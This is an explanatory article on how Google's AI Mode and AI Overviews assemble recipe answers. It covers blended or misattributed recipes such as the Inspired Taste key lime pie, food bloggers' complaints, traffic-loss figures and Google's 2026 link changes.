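# Google's 2026 changes to recipe links in AI Mode

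## How recipe sites earn money and how AI Mode answers a recipe search

On 4 March 2026, Google changed AI Mode, its conversational search, to show more links to recipe sites. Recipe bloggers had complained that AI Mode combined their recipes into unreliable new ones and kept readers from visiting their sites. Free recipe sites depend on those visits for income.

### What a visit is worth

Most recipe sites are free to read and earn money from advertisements. A company that manages the advertising takes a share of the revenue and the blogger keeps the rest. Raptive, one of the larger of these companies, takes 25% and accepts sites with at least 25,000 page views a month. Most visits start with a Google search. Bjork Ostrom of the recipe site Pinch of Yum said in Food Blogger Pro's podcast episode *What Food Bloggers Need to Know About AI Search* that Google has always been the most important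 platform for food sites, because people go there to look for recipes.

Google counts an "impression" each time a link appears on someone's screen and a "click" each time someone opens it. Only clicks earn the recipe site money. Bloggers use RPM (rate per mille) to mean either income per thousand page views or income per thousand visits. The per-visit figure is higher for the same site because one visit can include several page views.

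*How I Made Over $530k From My Food Blog in 2025* reports that Midwest Foodie, a very successful blog, took in $534,433 that year, 97% of it from advertising. Its ad rate per thousand visits ranged from $59.71 in January to $86.45 in September, averaging about $73.70 across the year's 6.3 million visits. Productive Blogging's *How much do bloggers REALLY earn in 2026?* found an average of $33.16 per thousand page views among bloggers who live mainly from ads. At Midwest Foodie's ratio of about 1.34 pages per visit, that comes to roughly $44 per thousand visits. The survey is a rough guide to food blogs because it had only 129 respondents, all from its author's own audience and writing on every sort of subject.

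A recipe site has to buy the ingredients, cook the dish until it works, photograph it and write it up before the recipe can earn anything. Midwest Foodie listed $78,514 of expenses for 2025, the largest being $36,868 for contract labour. The list did not include the owner's own hours in the kitchen. For most of the year, she paid for outside photography and published three recipes a week instead of two, but she saw little return and went back to two a week with her own photos.

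A hypothetical site that gets 100,000 visits a month and loses 40% of them is left with 60,000. The 40% is illustrative, not an estimate of AI Mode's effect.

| Advertising rate | Income at 100,000 visits | Income at 60,000 visits | Monthly loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $73.70 per thousand visits (Midwest Foodie's 2025 average) | $7,370 | $4,422 | $2,948 |
| About $44 per thousand visits (Productive Blogging's survey rate, converted) | $4,400 | $2,640 | $1,760 |

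If the site also spends $2,000 a month on ingredients, photography and hosting, those bills stay the same. The blogger's monthly profit then falls by 55% at the higher rate, from $5,370 to $2,422, and by 73% at the lower rate, from $2,400 to $640.

Two things can reduce this loss in practice. Google is rarely a site's only source of readers, so if it sends 60% of the visits, a 40% fall in Google traffic is a 24% fall overall. Higher advertising rates can also offset lost traffic. Midwest Foodie lost about 20% of its traffic in 2025 (its owner suspected both a change in Google's ranking and AI) but still earned slightly more than the year before, because the rate per thousand went up. There is a limit to how much higher rates can offset, though. To make up for a 40% loss of visits, the hypothetical site would need its rate to rise by two thirds, from $73.70 to about $123.

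### The results page, AI Overviews and AI Mode

Recipe sites built their business around Google's ordinary results page, which is a ranked list of links, many with a photograph and a star rating. Google now also shows searchers AI-written text in two ways.

An AI Overview is a summary that Google places on that same results page, usually above the links. Google introduced it to American users in May 2024. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, an Overview appears only when Google's systems predict it will add something to the normal results, and often it does not appear. Users cannot switch the feature off, but after searching they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

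AI Mode is a separate, conversational search. It answers the whole query in AI-written text with supporting links, and users can ask follow-up questions. It was still an experiment in March 2025, when Google published *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*. Google opened it to users across the United States in May 2025, as Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique* recorded that week, and expanded it globally in October. AI Mode and AI Overviews may run on different models and show different links, so a site can have a link in one but not the other for the same dish.

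AI Overviews and AI Mode have become harder to tell apart. Adam Gallagher, who founded the recipe site Inspired Taste with his wife Joanne, described on the Food Blogger Pro podcast how people usually move from one to the other. Someone searches on a phone, sees an AI Overview, taps "show more" and lands in AI Mode without having chosen it. The original search is already entered as the first question, and the AI answer fills the screen. In July 2026, Pichai (2026) told investors in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had joined the two features into one search experience. *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* (Kanchwala) reported that by October the company was merging traditional search into it as well.

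Use of AI Mode has grown very quickly. Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, reported 75 million daily users in October 2025, and by July 2026 it had passed one billion monthly users. The two counts are not directly comparable, since someone who uses AI Mode once a month adds to the monthly count but hardly affects the daily one. AI Overviews reach over 2.5 billion people a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. In its October 2026 remarks, Google gave no newer total for AI Mode but said that its queries are about three times as long as traditional ones and that one in five involves voice, an image or a document.

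None of these figures separates out recipes. Pichai also said in July that Google's AI features send billions of clicks to websites every week. If "billions" means two or three, that is about one click per AI Overviews user per week. The figure also doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without the AI text, which a recipe blogger would want to know. Pearl (2026), in *If You're Reading This, You're Probably an AI Bot*, cites a study in which 75% of people who used AI Mode stayed inside it. Google called the study unrepresentative and complained that two of its seven tasks told participants to click out. That criticism of the design is fair, but those instructions would presumably have lowered the 75% figure.

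### One search for banana bread

When someone types "banana bread recipe" into AI Mode, the system first breaks the request into many related searches and runs them at the same time, which Google calls "query fan-out". Google's guide for website owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that one question can turn into dozens of searches. For banana bread, they might include "how many bananas for one loaf", "banana bread oven temperature" and "how to keep banana bread moist", though these examples are guesses.

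Google's normal ranking systems then retrieve pages from its index for each of the smaller searches. A page is eligible if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet of it. In this process, which Google calls grounding, the system fetches web pages when somebody asks a question and uses them to write the answer. Training is a separate, earlier process in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of text. Bloggers often confuse the two. Ostrom, for instance, described an AI recipe as the average of everything the model had been trained on. Grounding uses fewer and more current sources, and Google advises site owners to correct errors on their pages so that AI answers represent them accurately.

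Fan-out already changes what a site gains from ranking first for "banana bread recipe". On the results page, the site gets the most prominent link for the whole dish, but in AI Mode it may supply the ingredients while another site that ranks better for oven temperatures supplies the temperature.

Then a model writes one answer. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google Search, described the same order in an interview that Search Engine Journal covered, with parallel searches first, then results for each, then a single text synthesized from them. The model keeps changing. *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, Google had rolled out a version of Gemini 4 in AI Mode to all users, with a different one for paying subscribers. The errors that bloggers collected in earlier months came from older models and may be more or less common now.

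AI Mode can mix recipes when it writes its answer. For example, one banana bread recipe might make enough batter to fill a large tin and need 65 minutes in the oven, while another makes half as much and needs 40 minutes at the same temperature. An answer that combines the first recipe's quantities with the second's baking time will produce a loaf with a raw middle. Every number in it would come from a real page, but nobody would have tested the combination. Gallagher and other bloggers call this a "Frankenstein recipe".

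Google argues that grounding makes answers more accurate, which is plausible for many questions. If five pages give the same closing time for a museum, that time is probably right. Recipes are harder to combine because their numbers depend on one another. In a banana bread recipe, for example, the baking time depends on the tin, which depends on the amount of batter, which depends on the number of bananas. Even if the model retrieves good pages, combining them can break those relations. An answer that follows one page from start to finish avoids this problem, but it also gives the cook everything that page had to offer.

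The links come last. Google describes them as prominent, clickable links to pages that support the information in the response. In May 2026, it announced that it would place more of them next to the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*. A link can still be missing for several reasons. A sentence may draw on two pages but link to only one. A detail may come from the model's training, so there is no retrieved page to link to. The system may also link to the wrong page.

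In December 2025 Gallagher wrote to Nick Fox, the Google executive in charge of search, that AI answers were using Inspired Taste's name, photographs and videos with incorrect links or no link to the recipe page. He said that other well-established recipe sites had the same trouble. His complaint shows that such answers occurred, but it didn't include a count. A count would be hard to get because, as Ostrom noted, an AI Overview can appear for an hour and then vanish before anybody reproduces it.

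### Recipe markup and branded search

Bloggers can use recipe markup to tell search engines which details belong together. The markup is a set of machine-readable labels in a page's code that identify the ingredients, times, author and ratings. For example, a label such as "cookTime" can be attached to the figure in "bake for 65 minutes". Recipe markup is a type of structured data, which Ostrom counts among the technical jobs that food bloggers learned to do because Google recommended them. Google's guide says that pages don't need structured data to appear in AI answers, but recommends it for "rich results", the more detailed listings on the results page, where it can help a site get a picture and a star rating. Bloggers can't use the markup to require an AI answer to keep a baking time with the tin size it applies to.

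Recipe sites have more to lose in a branded search, which names the site as well as the dish, such as "inspired taste pork loin" or "Pinch of Yum French toast". Someone who searches for "banana bread recipe" would accept a good recipe from any site, but someone who adds a site's name has already decided whose recipe to cook. The site should be surer of that visit than of any other, but it may lose the visit if AI Mode answers with a recipe under the site's name. If the recipe is also wrong, Ostrom pointed out, the cook has no reason to suspect the AI and will blame the site. Gallagher said on the same podcast that such branded recipes had become rarer in AI Overviews after he, Raptive and others protested, but that they still came up all the time in AI Mode.

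## The key lime pie comparison and other errors in AI recipes

On 11 February 2026, Adam and Joanne Gallagher published a video in which they made two key lime pies, one from the recipe on Inspired Taste and the other from a recipe that AI Mode had presented as theirs. PPC Land reported that both recipes used five egg yolks but differed in most other ways.

Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, had received yet another version of the key lime pie recipe in late January from Gemini, Google's chatbot. He was using Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini and AI Mode draw on a person's email, photos, searches and YouTube history. Gabe (2026), in *The Power of Personal Intelligence in Gemini and AI Mode*, explained that Gemini had data showing he often visited Inspired Taste. It gave him the recipe under the site's name. Adam Gallagher then checked the recipe and listed its mistakes, which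 Search Engine Roundtable published in *Google Personal Intelligence Creates AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026).

| | Inspired Taste | AI Mode version in the video | Gemini version shown to Gabe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweetened condensed milk | One can | Two cans | Not reported |
| Egg yolks | Five | Five | Three |
| Cream | Yes | None | None |
| Lime zest | Yes | None | Not reported |
| Sugar | Yes | None | Not reported |
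| Lime juice | Full amount | Less | Less |
| Baking time | As published | Different | Different |

The cream matters most to the Gallaghers, who call it their secret ingredient. Gemini left it out and apparently gave Gabe a different secret, using only three yolks, which it credited to the site's readers. Gallagher replied that no reader had ever suggested this. He also complained that the answer had no link to Inspired Taste, but Gabe told Search Engine Roundtable that Gemini did give him links to the source. Gabe then tried AI Mode, which showed cards beside the answer but still got the recipe wrong.

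The Gallaghers searched many times before picking a version to bake, and said almost every search gave them a different recipe. Personalisation could explain why Gabe's pie differed from theirs, but probably not why their own results kept changing. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and AI Mode may also retrieve different pages each time. Either could change the quantities in a recipe, for example from one can of milk to two.

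The Gallaghers chose an AI version of the pie that was edible, though they said they had been tempted to bake one that would have ended in disaster. They preferred their own pie but did not describe how the AI one tasted. When Gabe asked whether it was really bad or fairly close, they answered that the bigger picture was more important. The video is therefore good evidence of what AI Mode wrote under their name, but not of how the result tastes.

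The AI version may have worked because it was close to a common type of key lime pie. *Key Lime Pie Recipe*, on Sally's Baking Addiction, also uses two cans of condensed milk, with four yolks and no cream or added sugar in the filling. It averages 4.8 stars from 140 reviews. It includes zest and a full cup of lime juice, so the AI pie was not a copy of it, but AI Mode could have taken its quantities from a similar page. Nobody has traced them, so the comparison shows that the label was false but not that AI Mode blended several recipes.

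### Pho, banana bread, Christmas cake and pizza glue

In the pho example, AI Mode got the method wrong by describing Inspired Taste's recipe as a "shortcut" version made with store-bought beef broth. According to PPC Land (2026), the recipe starts with making the broth from scratch and specifically advises against the store-bought kind. Someone who didn't already know the recipe would not notice the error.

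A search for Inspired Taste's banana bread used to show a direct link to the recipe at the top of the page. The Gallaghers recorded a search that instead produced an AI recipe under their name that differed from their own. They reported the same problem with their homemade mayonnaise. Joanne Gallagher told NBC News that the AI combines their ingredients with directions from another recipe or publisher (PPC Land, 2025).

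The Christmas cake recipe is by Eb Gargano, who runs the British-style recipe site Easy Peasy Foodie. According to The Star's *AI slop recipes are taking over the Internet* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, an AI version of her recipe called for baking a 6-inch cake for three to four hours at 320°F (160°C). Gargano said it would come out as charcoal. That baking time is plausible for a much larger fruit cake, so it could have come from a recipe for a bigger tin, although the report did not identify its source. Unlike the pho error, this one appeared in an AI Overview.

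The same is true of the most famous Google cooking error, the advice to put glue on pizza so that the cheese sticks. Gizmodo's *A New Way to Ruin Thanksgiving* mentioned it while covering the bloggers' complaints, and readers could easily take it for an example of what AI Mode does. The advice came from an AI Overview in May 2024, about ten months before Google announced AI Mode. The Overview had repeated an old Reddit comment, evidently a joke, whereas a Frankenstein recipe can go wrong even when every source is good. The glue episode is therefore very weak evidence of how often AI Mode gets a recipe wrong in 2026.

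### Four faults and what a link can do about them

The bloggers' complaint combines four faults: blending, false credit, copying and replacement. An answer can have more than one, but they need different remedies. Google's main response in 2026 was to add links.

Blending sources produces a Frankenstein recipe. Links to those sources would let a careful cook compare them and perhaps notice that the baking time was meant for a different tin, but the recipe on the screen would still be untested. To fix this, Google would have to follow one source throughout or stop giving a full recipe.

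**False credit** means that a recipe appears under the name of a site that didn't write it. If AI Mode puts Inspired Taste's name on a complete recipe from another site, Google can correct this by naming and linking to the right site. If the recipe is a blend, however, there is no right site to name. Gabe's pie had source links and was still wrong, and linking a blended recipe to Inspired Taste may make things worse, because the link makes the false credit more believable to anyone who doesn't open it.

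**Copying** means the AI reproduces a site's text almost word for word. Gallagher often calls the AI recipes plagiarised, but his key lime pie is a poor example of copying because the AI version kept so little of the original. Search Engine Land's *Google and AI slop are ruining Thanksgiving for food bloggers* reports a closer case. Sarah Leung of The Woks of Life, a Chinese cooking site, complains that AI summaries about Chinese ingredients often draw directly on her family's reference work. Those pages explain ingredients, so even this is not a clear case of a copied recipe. A link can credit the writer of copied text, but it doesn't give Google permission to use it. Whether Google needs permission is a question of copyright law.

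**Replacement** can happen even when the AI recipe is accurate and credited to the right source. If the ingredients and steps are all on the screen, the cook has little reason to open the site. The Gallaghers said in their video's description that even a completely accurate AI recipe with a "tiny link" competes with them. A link helps only when people click it, and they are more likely to click if the answer leaves something out, for example by describing three kinds of key lime pie and leaving the quantities to the sites.

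Fixing the errors could make AI recipes more likely to replace the originals. A bad AI recipe gives a cook a reason to go back to the original, and that reason disappears if the AI recipe works. Google told Bloomberg, in a reply summarised by Search Engine Land, that users still open the recipes themselves and that an AI Overview is "a helpful starting point". That is a reasonable description of a short summary, but it fits a full AI recipe much less well because a cook can make the dish without opening the original.

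### How much the examples prove

Most of the examples come from people who lose money when AI answers replace visits to their sites. Tangermann, in *Thanksgiving Dinner Headed for Tragedy as Disastrous AI Recipes Devour Internet*, notes that Bloomberg spoke to 22 independent food creators. They know their own recipes and are well placed to spot a wrong quantity, but they have much more reason to publish bad answers than good ones.

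The way the Gallaghers chose their key lime pie example could bias it in both directions. They kept searching until they had many versions, which made it easier to find a bad one, but then they passed over the worst. One clear example is enough to establish that AI Mode put the Inspired Taste name on a recipe that wasn't theirs. The repeated searches also suggest that this wasn't an isolated error, at least for this pie, but they don't establish an error rate for key lime pies or for recipes in general.

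Gabe's result adds some independent support, because he used a different account and does not run a recipe site. He is sympathetic to the Gallaghers but has also reported evidence in Google's favour. On 30 December 2025, in a post that Search Engine Roundtable added to its coverage, he wrote that several searches the Gallaghers had publicised no longer produced Frankenstein recipes and that Inspired Taste ranked prominently again. About a month later, he received the wrong pie recipe himself. In early March, the Gallaghers said AI Mode still gave full recipes with errors by default, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Recipe Widget Sucks Searchers Into AI Frankenstein Recipes* (2026).

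Other people have also reported problems with AI recipes. The NBC segment showed one home cook whose AI recipe had turned into a slimy, crunchy lump of sugar, and a chicken and potato dish that was beyond saving. PPC Land doesn't identify which AI system wrote either recipe. Joe Youngblood, an industry analyst, said in response to the key lime pie video that he had cooked from an AI Overview and would never do so again. These are real failures, but people are more likely to tell a journalist or post online about a ruined dinner than an ordinary one.

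A fair test would fix the list of dishes before anyone searched, repeat each search from several accounts and keep every answer. Cooks would then make the AI recipes and published ones without knowing where any of them came from. The sample would not have to be huge, because if a hundred randomly chosen answers contained no serious error, the true rate would probably be below about 3%. However, an outsider would struggle to get a representative sample because Personal Intelligence changes the answers for each user. Gabe argues that tracking tools can't capture what real users see. Google could run the test more easily, since it can sample the answers it has served.

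### Studies of AI-written recipes

Researchers have studied AI recipes more systematically, but mostly with other companies' models and with questions that only partly overlap with the bloggers'. The work closest to the idea of a Frankenstein recipe is Kvapil and Fajčík's *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025), which examines where a model's ingredients and steps come from. They had Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, write five versions each of 20 recipes, including paella, tzatziki and Thai green curry, and kept the best version of each. Seven annotators then spent 148 hours comparing the recipes with 360 web pages, 18 for each dish.

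Of the 247 ingredients in Mixtral's recipes, only eight had no exact match on those pages. The researchers searched for each of the eight and found a published recipe for the dish that contained it. They concluded that Mixtral probably uses only ingredients it has seen in training. About five pages together were enough to cover nearly all the ingredients in a recipe. One would expect this if the model blends recipes, but also if a human cook had written them, since most recipes for paella share most of their ingredients.

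The steps were harder to trace. Annotators found no exact match for 29 of them, about 8%. Twelve of those came from a single fettuccine Alfredo recipe, which called for making the pasta from scratch, while all the web pages used ready-made pasta. These results don't measure how often Mixtral's recipes fail. The researchers picked the best of five attempts, partly by looking for obvious mistakes, such as an instruction to dry grated cucumber with a paper towel that would fall apart. This removed many of the errors that an accuracy study would need to count. Mixtral also generated its recipes from its training alone, whereas AI Mode retrieves pages when someone searches.

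*AI Recipe Blog Is Evaluated Similarly to a Recipe Blog* (2025) tested how readers judge AI recipes on the page. A team at Utah State University randomly assigned 948 students to look at one of two recipe blogs, one written by students in a food course and the other with recipes by GPT-4. The two groups gave similar ratings for how easy the recipes were, how long they took and how common the ingredients were. The human blog scored slightly better on cost, probably because the researchers had asked GPT-4 for some dishes with expensive ingredients such as salmon.

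Nobody tested the AI recipes before they went on the blog, and the researchers did not ask the students to cook anything, so the ratings measure how the recipes looked. This is still relevant to AI Mode because people normally decide whether to trust a recipe by reading it. About 43% of the students said they would be less willing to use a blog if they knew AI had written it, and about the same share said it would make no difference. The data come from late 2023, so attitudes may have changed since. Katie Kraus, who led the research, said in Gilbert's *Stirring Up Trouble* that some AI recipes will turn out well because they draw on existing ones, but using them for more complicated dishes is "a gamble".

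Two other studies measure creativity and healthiness, but a recipe could do well on both and still produce a raw cake. *Cooking Up Creativity* (2025) had five people rate the creativity of each recombined recipe, mostly from a short summary. *LLM-based healthiness?* compared AI recipes with nutrition guidelines from the World Health Organization and the UK's Food Standards Agency.

Carleton College's *Can AI Bake?* describes a contest, meant as entertainment, in which judges tasted cookies made from 14 recipes that students had created with varying amounts of AI help. A lavender and lemon cookie won, while the only recipe written entirely by AI, a no-bake cookie with miso, sumac and lime, finished near the bottom. Because the flavor combinations were so unusual, the contest is weak evidence about AI recipes for ordinary foods like banana bread.

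Automatic checks could catch some of these errors before a cook sees them. *Losses that Cook* (2026), a paper on making AI recipes more correct, recommends checking whether times and temperatures fall within a normal range and whether the ingredients match the steps. A simple range check might pass Gargano's cake, because 160°C is a normal temperature for a cake and three to four hours is possible for a large fruit cake. The check would have to compare the time with the size of the tin. The key lime pie would probably pass even that, because it is a workable recipe. To catch the pie's error, Google would have to compare the answer with the Inspired Taste page it names.

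Food safety is the most serious concern and the one with the least direct evidence. Haven Bailey, a food safety specialist, told NBC that an AI recipe could give the wrong temperature for chicken. Recipes written by people often have the same problem. *The Missing Ingredient* (Morrison and Young, 2019) examined 479 meat recipes on popular blogs and found that only 16.9% recommended using a thermometer. Of the 79 recipes that gave a final temperature, 31 gave the wrong one. In an NC State University study of 1,497 recipes in popular cookbooks, only 8.2% gave a final temperature.

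These figures are several years old, and the blogs may have improved since. Still, they mean that an AI recipe isn't necessarily less safe than the page it replaces. Retrieving popular recipes also doesn't guarantee a safe answer, because an AI system could accurately repeat one of those 31 wrong temperatures for chicken.

Home canning leaves less room for error. Oklahoma State University Extension (2026) warned that even small changes in ingredients, acidity, processing time or jar size can affect whether preserved food is safe. An AI answer that combined the vegetables from one canning recipe with the processing time from another could change several of these at once. Unlike a burnt cake, a badly canned jar of beans can look and smell normal.

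## The bloggers' complaint to Google and their reported traffic losses

The complaint reached a wide audience in the week of Thanksgiving 2025, when Bloomberg published its report on AI recipes. Recipe sites get some of their heaviest traffic between then and New Year. Eb Gargano can normally predict when American readers will start looking for her turkey instructions and when her Christmas cake will start its yearly rise in the search results. The Star reported that those patterns were breaking down that autumn. CBS had covered the story by 28 November, according to posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable.

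On 1 December, Nick Fox announced several features for publishers on LinkedIn. One of them, Preferred Sources, lets people choose outlets they want to see more often, and Fox said that people click through to a site twice as often once they have chosen it. PPC Land pointed out that the feature does little for recipe sites because it works in Top Stories, Google's box of news links. Fox also promised more links inside AI Mode's answers, which was closer to what the bloggers wanted. Adam Gallagher replied publicly the next day with his complaint about wrong and missing links. He said the problem affected a wide range of sites and asked for "an official channel to resolve it".

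Joanne Gallagher then posted a video on 5 December warning readers about AI recipes that carried the site's name. Adam Gallagher later said that many readers hadn't known about these recipes, and that some now suspected one had caused a recent dish to fail.

The Guardian followed on 15 December with accounts from other food writers, several of which Landymore retells in *Google’s AI Summaries Are Destroying the Lives of Recipe Developers*. Karen Tedesco of Familystyle Food asked AI Mode for Italian meatballs and got a recipe that drew on hers and nine other sources, including a Washington Post recipe for Greek meatballs. Matt Rodbard, who edits the food site Taste, spoke of "an extinction event" for sites that depend on advertising. Jim Delmage of Sip and Feast said that many creators were afraid to talk about the issue because their livelihood was at stake.

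The Gallaghers say NBC aired its interview with them on Friday 19 December, though PPC Land gives the date as the 21st, when the couple posted about it. They said they had more interviews scheduled and would continue until something changed. Adam Gallagher spoke to NPR, the American public radio network, on 25 January 2026. He blamed ChatGPT as well as Google for false Inspired Taste recipes, according to Iowa Public Radio's transcript, *Adam Gallagher of food blog Inspired Taste discusses the dangers*.

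### What the bloggers asked for

Adam Gallagher made the most specific demands. He told Food Blogger Pro in April 2026 that he tries to be clear about what he wants because someone at Google has to turn a complaint into a task for an engineer.

His main demand is that AI Mode stop giving a full AI recipe by default when someone searches for a recipe, and link directly to the creators instead. He wants this for generic searches such as "hummus recipe" as well as branded ones such as "inspired taste hummus", though he objects most strongly to AI recipes in branded searches. He doesn't seem to mind a short AI summary. When Google tried putting recipe cards back on its ordinary results page, with a brief Overview further down, he called it "much more promising", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Makes Recipe Results More Publisher Friendly*. He and Joanne were still making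 their main demand that summer, writing that the full default recipe "really needs to go" in a reply that appears in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Improves Links For Recipes, Again* (2026).

The Gallaghers also want AI Mode to credit them with a link to the recipe page on their own site. In March 2026 they complained that it never cited that page and linked only to third parties. Search Engine Roundtable reported that they also said a correct citation wouldn't fix the problem.

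Gallagher told NPR that training would be fine if sites could "opt in or out". An opt-in would require Google to get a site's agreement before using its recipes, while an opt-out would let Google use them until the owner objected, which many owners of small sites would probably never get round to doing.

Neither would stop the answers he complains about most, because AI Mode could still retrieve a site's recipes through grounding even if the site had withheld them from training. Google offers a control called Google-Extended, but Gallagher said it affects the Gemini app and not Search. Inspired Taste blocked it for a while, then lifted the block to see what would happen, and got about 300 citations and no traffic. Blocking Google's main crawler would remove the site from search results. Gallagher said Paul Bannister of Raptive calls this the "hostage dilemma".

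The request for an official channel comes from how bloggers deal with ordinary copying. If another website copies a photograph or a block of text, the owner can send a takedown notice to the site's host under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law. Bjork Ostrom said this process doesn't work the same way for an AI Mode result.

Gallagher instead uses what he calls "polite shaming", posting screenshots and videos and tagging the Google executives responsible. This can help because, he found, the Google engineers he spoke to had often never seen the answers in question. But it works best for people with a large following and national press coverage. Most recipe bloggers have neither, and some are too nervous to try.

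### What each figure measures

The figures in the press reports look comparable but describe different things.

| Who | What fell | Reported fall | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carrie Forrest, Clean Eating Kitchen | Traffic to the whole site | About 80% | Two years |
| Eb Gargano, Easy Peasy Foodie | Traffic to one turkey recipe | 40% | One year |
| Adam Gallagher, Inspired Taste | Clicks on some cocktail searches | 30% or about 40% | After AI Overviews appeared on them |
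| Many of the creators in Bloomberg's report | Traffic from Google | 30% to 80% | Not stated |
| Midwest Foodie | Traffic to the whole site | About 20% | 2025 |

Gargano's reported 40% traffic loss was for her turkey recipe only, according to Fortune's version of the Bloomberg report. Search Engine Land applied the figure to her "recipe traffic", which sounds like the whole site. The figure compares one November with the previous one, so the usual rise before Thanksgiving is in both numbers. The comparison doesn't show whether the recipe had also dropped in Google's ranking.

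The 30% to 80% range comes from people who agreed to talk to a reporter about AI recipes, so it is not an estimate of what happened to the average food blog. Bloggers whose traffic was steady had little reason to take part. Delmage's remark about fear suggests that some bloggers with heavy losses may also have kept quiet, which would bias the range in the other direction.

#### Carrie Forrest's 80%

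Forrest's site, which publishes gluten-free and dairy-free recipes, had close to a million page views a month at its peak. It now gets about 200,000, according to Bauman (2026) in *How Carrie Forrest Is Rebuilding After Losing 80% of Her Traffic*. Her monthly advertising income fell from between $20,000 and $30,000 to between $4,000 and $5,000. Her Amazon commissions fell from about $35,000 in 2022 to no more than $200 a month. She once had about 13 contractors and has let nearly all of them go.

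She blames AI Overviews for most of this, and the timing partly supports her. In Food Blogger Pro's *Reinventing a Food Blog After an 80% Traffic Drop*, she recalls some "wobbling" in early 2024 and a real decline that summer. AI Overviews didn't launch until that May, so the earlier wobbling probably had another cause.

Her site was also unusually exposed to AI Overviews. In one year she published almost every day, choosing subjects people searched for on Google, such as how to freeze sweet potatoes or how to cut a banana. An AI Overview can answer those questions in a few lines, and she says it now answers all of them. Lagidze (2026), in *One food blogger watched her traffic fall*, treats her as typical of food bloggers because the industry had recommended this strategy for years. But instructions for cutting a banana are much easier to replace than a tested cake recipe, so her case is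 good evidence about simple kitchen questions and weaker evidence about full recipes. It also provides little evidence about AI Mode, which Google didn't announce until the following March.

Forrest also lost traffic from "web stories", a slideshow format that Google used to promote in search. For two or three years they brought her hundreds of thousands of page views a month, but Bauman reports that they had largely disappeared from Google by around 2023. If her traffic peaked in 2022, as Bauman says, this loss could explain a large part of the fall. If 2023 was her best year, as she told Food Blogger Pro, it explains much less, because the site was still doing well without web stories.

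She also cut her output from roughly 350 new or republished posts in 2023 to about 50 a year, partly because of the lost income, but fewer new posts would reduce traffic further. She had been through a similar fall before. Food Blogger Pro's *How to Overcome a 60% Dip in Traffic* (2020) covers a drop years before AI Overviews existed, after which she refreshed or deleted nearly two thirds of her content.

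#### Gallagher's cocktails

Gallagher's cocktail figures are the most informative of the group, though they cover only a few searches. Inspired Taste ranked first for "cosmopolitan" and several other drinks. He said that when AI Overviews began appearing above those results, impressions held steady or rose, but clicks dropped immediately. Bloomberg reported the drop as 30%, while Gallagher, in April 2026, recalled it as 40%.

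Impressions should have fallen if people had stopped looking for cosmopolitans or had gone to TikTok or ChatGPT instead, but they did not. The page also still ranked first, so a drop in ranking does not explain the lost traffic. That leaves a change in what people did once they saw the results page. The Overview is the obvious candidate, though Google tests other features there too.

Cocktails are also among the easiest recipes to replace, since many need only a few ingredients and a shaker. The effect could be smaller for a layered cake. Gallagher says he can't check this for AI Mode because Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, doesn't let him track those clicks properly.

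#### Sites that did better

A few food publishers have reported small losses or none. Dotdash Meredith, which owned Allrecipes and Serious Eats, said in May 2025 that AI Overviews appeared on about a third of searches related to its content. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, described "a little performance decline on those pages". These remarks covered all of the company's subjects, not only food, and came before AI Mode opened to everyone in the United States. Midwest Foodie's loss was the smallest in the table above.

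Sharlene Murrell of Good Enough Moming quickly built up her food blog's traffic and income after leaving her day job, as she explained in Food Blogger Pro's *Leaving Your Day Job and Scaling a Food Blog with Pinterest* (2026). Pinterest drove that growth, so her success shows that a food blog can still grow in other ways, but it doesn't show that traffic from Google held up. Replacing Google would be harder for a site like Inspired Taste, which depends on search. Gallagher said that ChatGPT sent it about 80 clicks in six months.

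### Other reasons for losing traffic

Google changes its ranking systems several times a year, and a single change can halve a site's traffic within weeks. Ostrom said food bloggers were familiar with such losses before AI Overviews. A September 2023 change hurt many sites but not Forrest's. In October 2024, Google began testing a Quick View button with selected creators. It opened a recipe's ingredients and instructions inside the search page, so it could reduce visits to a site even without an AI-written recipe.

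Some people now look for recipes on social media. Food & Drink Technology's *Three in four Brits get food inspiration from social media* (2026) reports that 75% of 2,000 people polled for Florette, a salad brand, said they found recipes and meal ideas online each week. The headline attributes all of that to social media, but "online" presumably includes food blogs. The poll also gives no earlier figure, so it can't show how many readers the blogs have lost to TikTok.

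AI can also take readers from recipe sites in ways unrelated to Google's answers. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may never search Google, so the blogger sees only a fall in impressions. Bloggers told Bloomberg that AI-run websites had copied their entire catalogues, rewording the instructions and altering the photographs. These copies could compete with the originals in the search ranking. Recipe sites have probably driven some readers away themselves. Rodbard complained of pop-up windows and pages that crash because they carry so many ads.

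These changes happened over the same few years, and bloggers can see only their combined effect on traffic. Even an exact date may not identify the cause of a loss. Creators told The Guardian that their traffic had plunged since AI Mode launched in March 2025, but AI Mode was still an experiment until May. Few searchers could have used it at first, so an immediate plunge would need another cause, perhaps the spread of AI Overviews.

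Isolating the effect of AI answers would require comparing similar searches with and without them, ideally by randomly assigning users to each. Bloggers can't do this because Google controls the results page. Researchers did this for AI Overviews in a 2026 experiment, though not for recipes in particular.

### Google's public replies

Google told Bloomberg that AI Overviews are a starting point and that people still click through to recipes. This is consistent with the bloggers' reported losses. If 1,000 people used to open a recipe and 600 do now, people still click through, but visits have fallen by 40%. Google would have to publish click counts from before and after AI Overviews to settle the matter, and it gave none in its reply.

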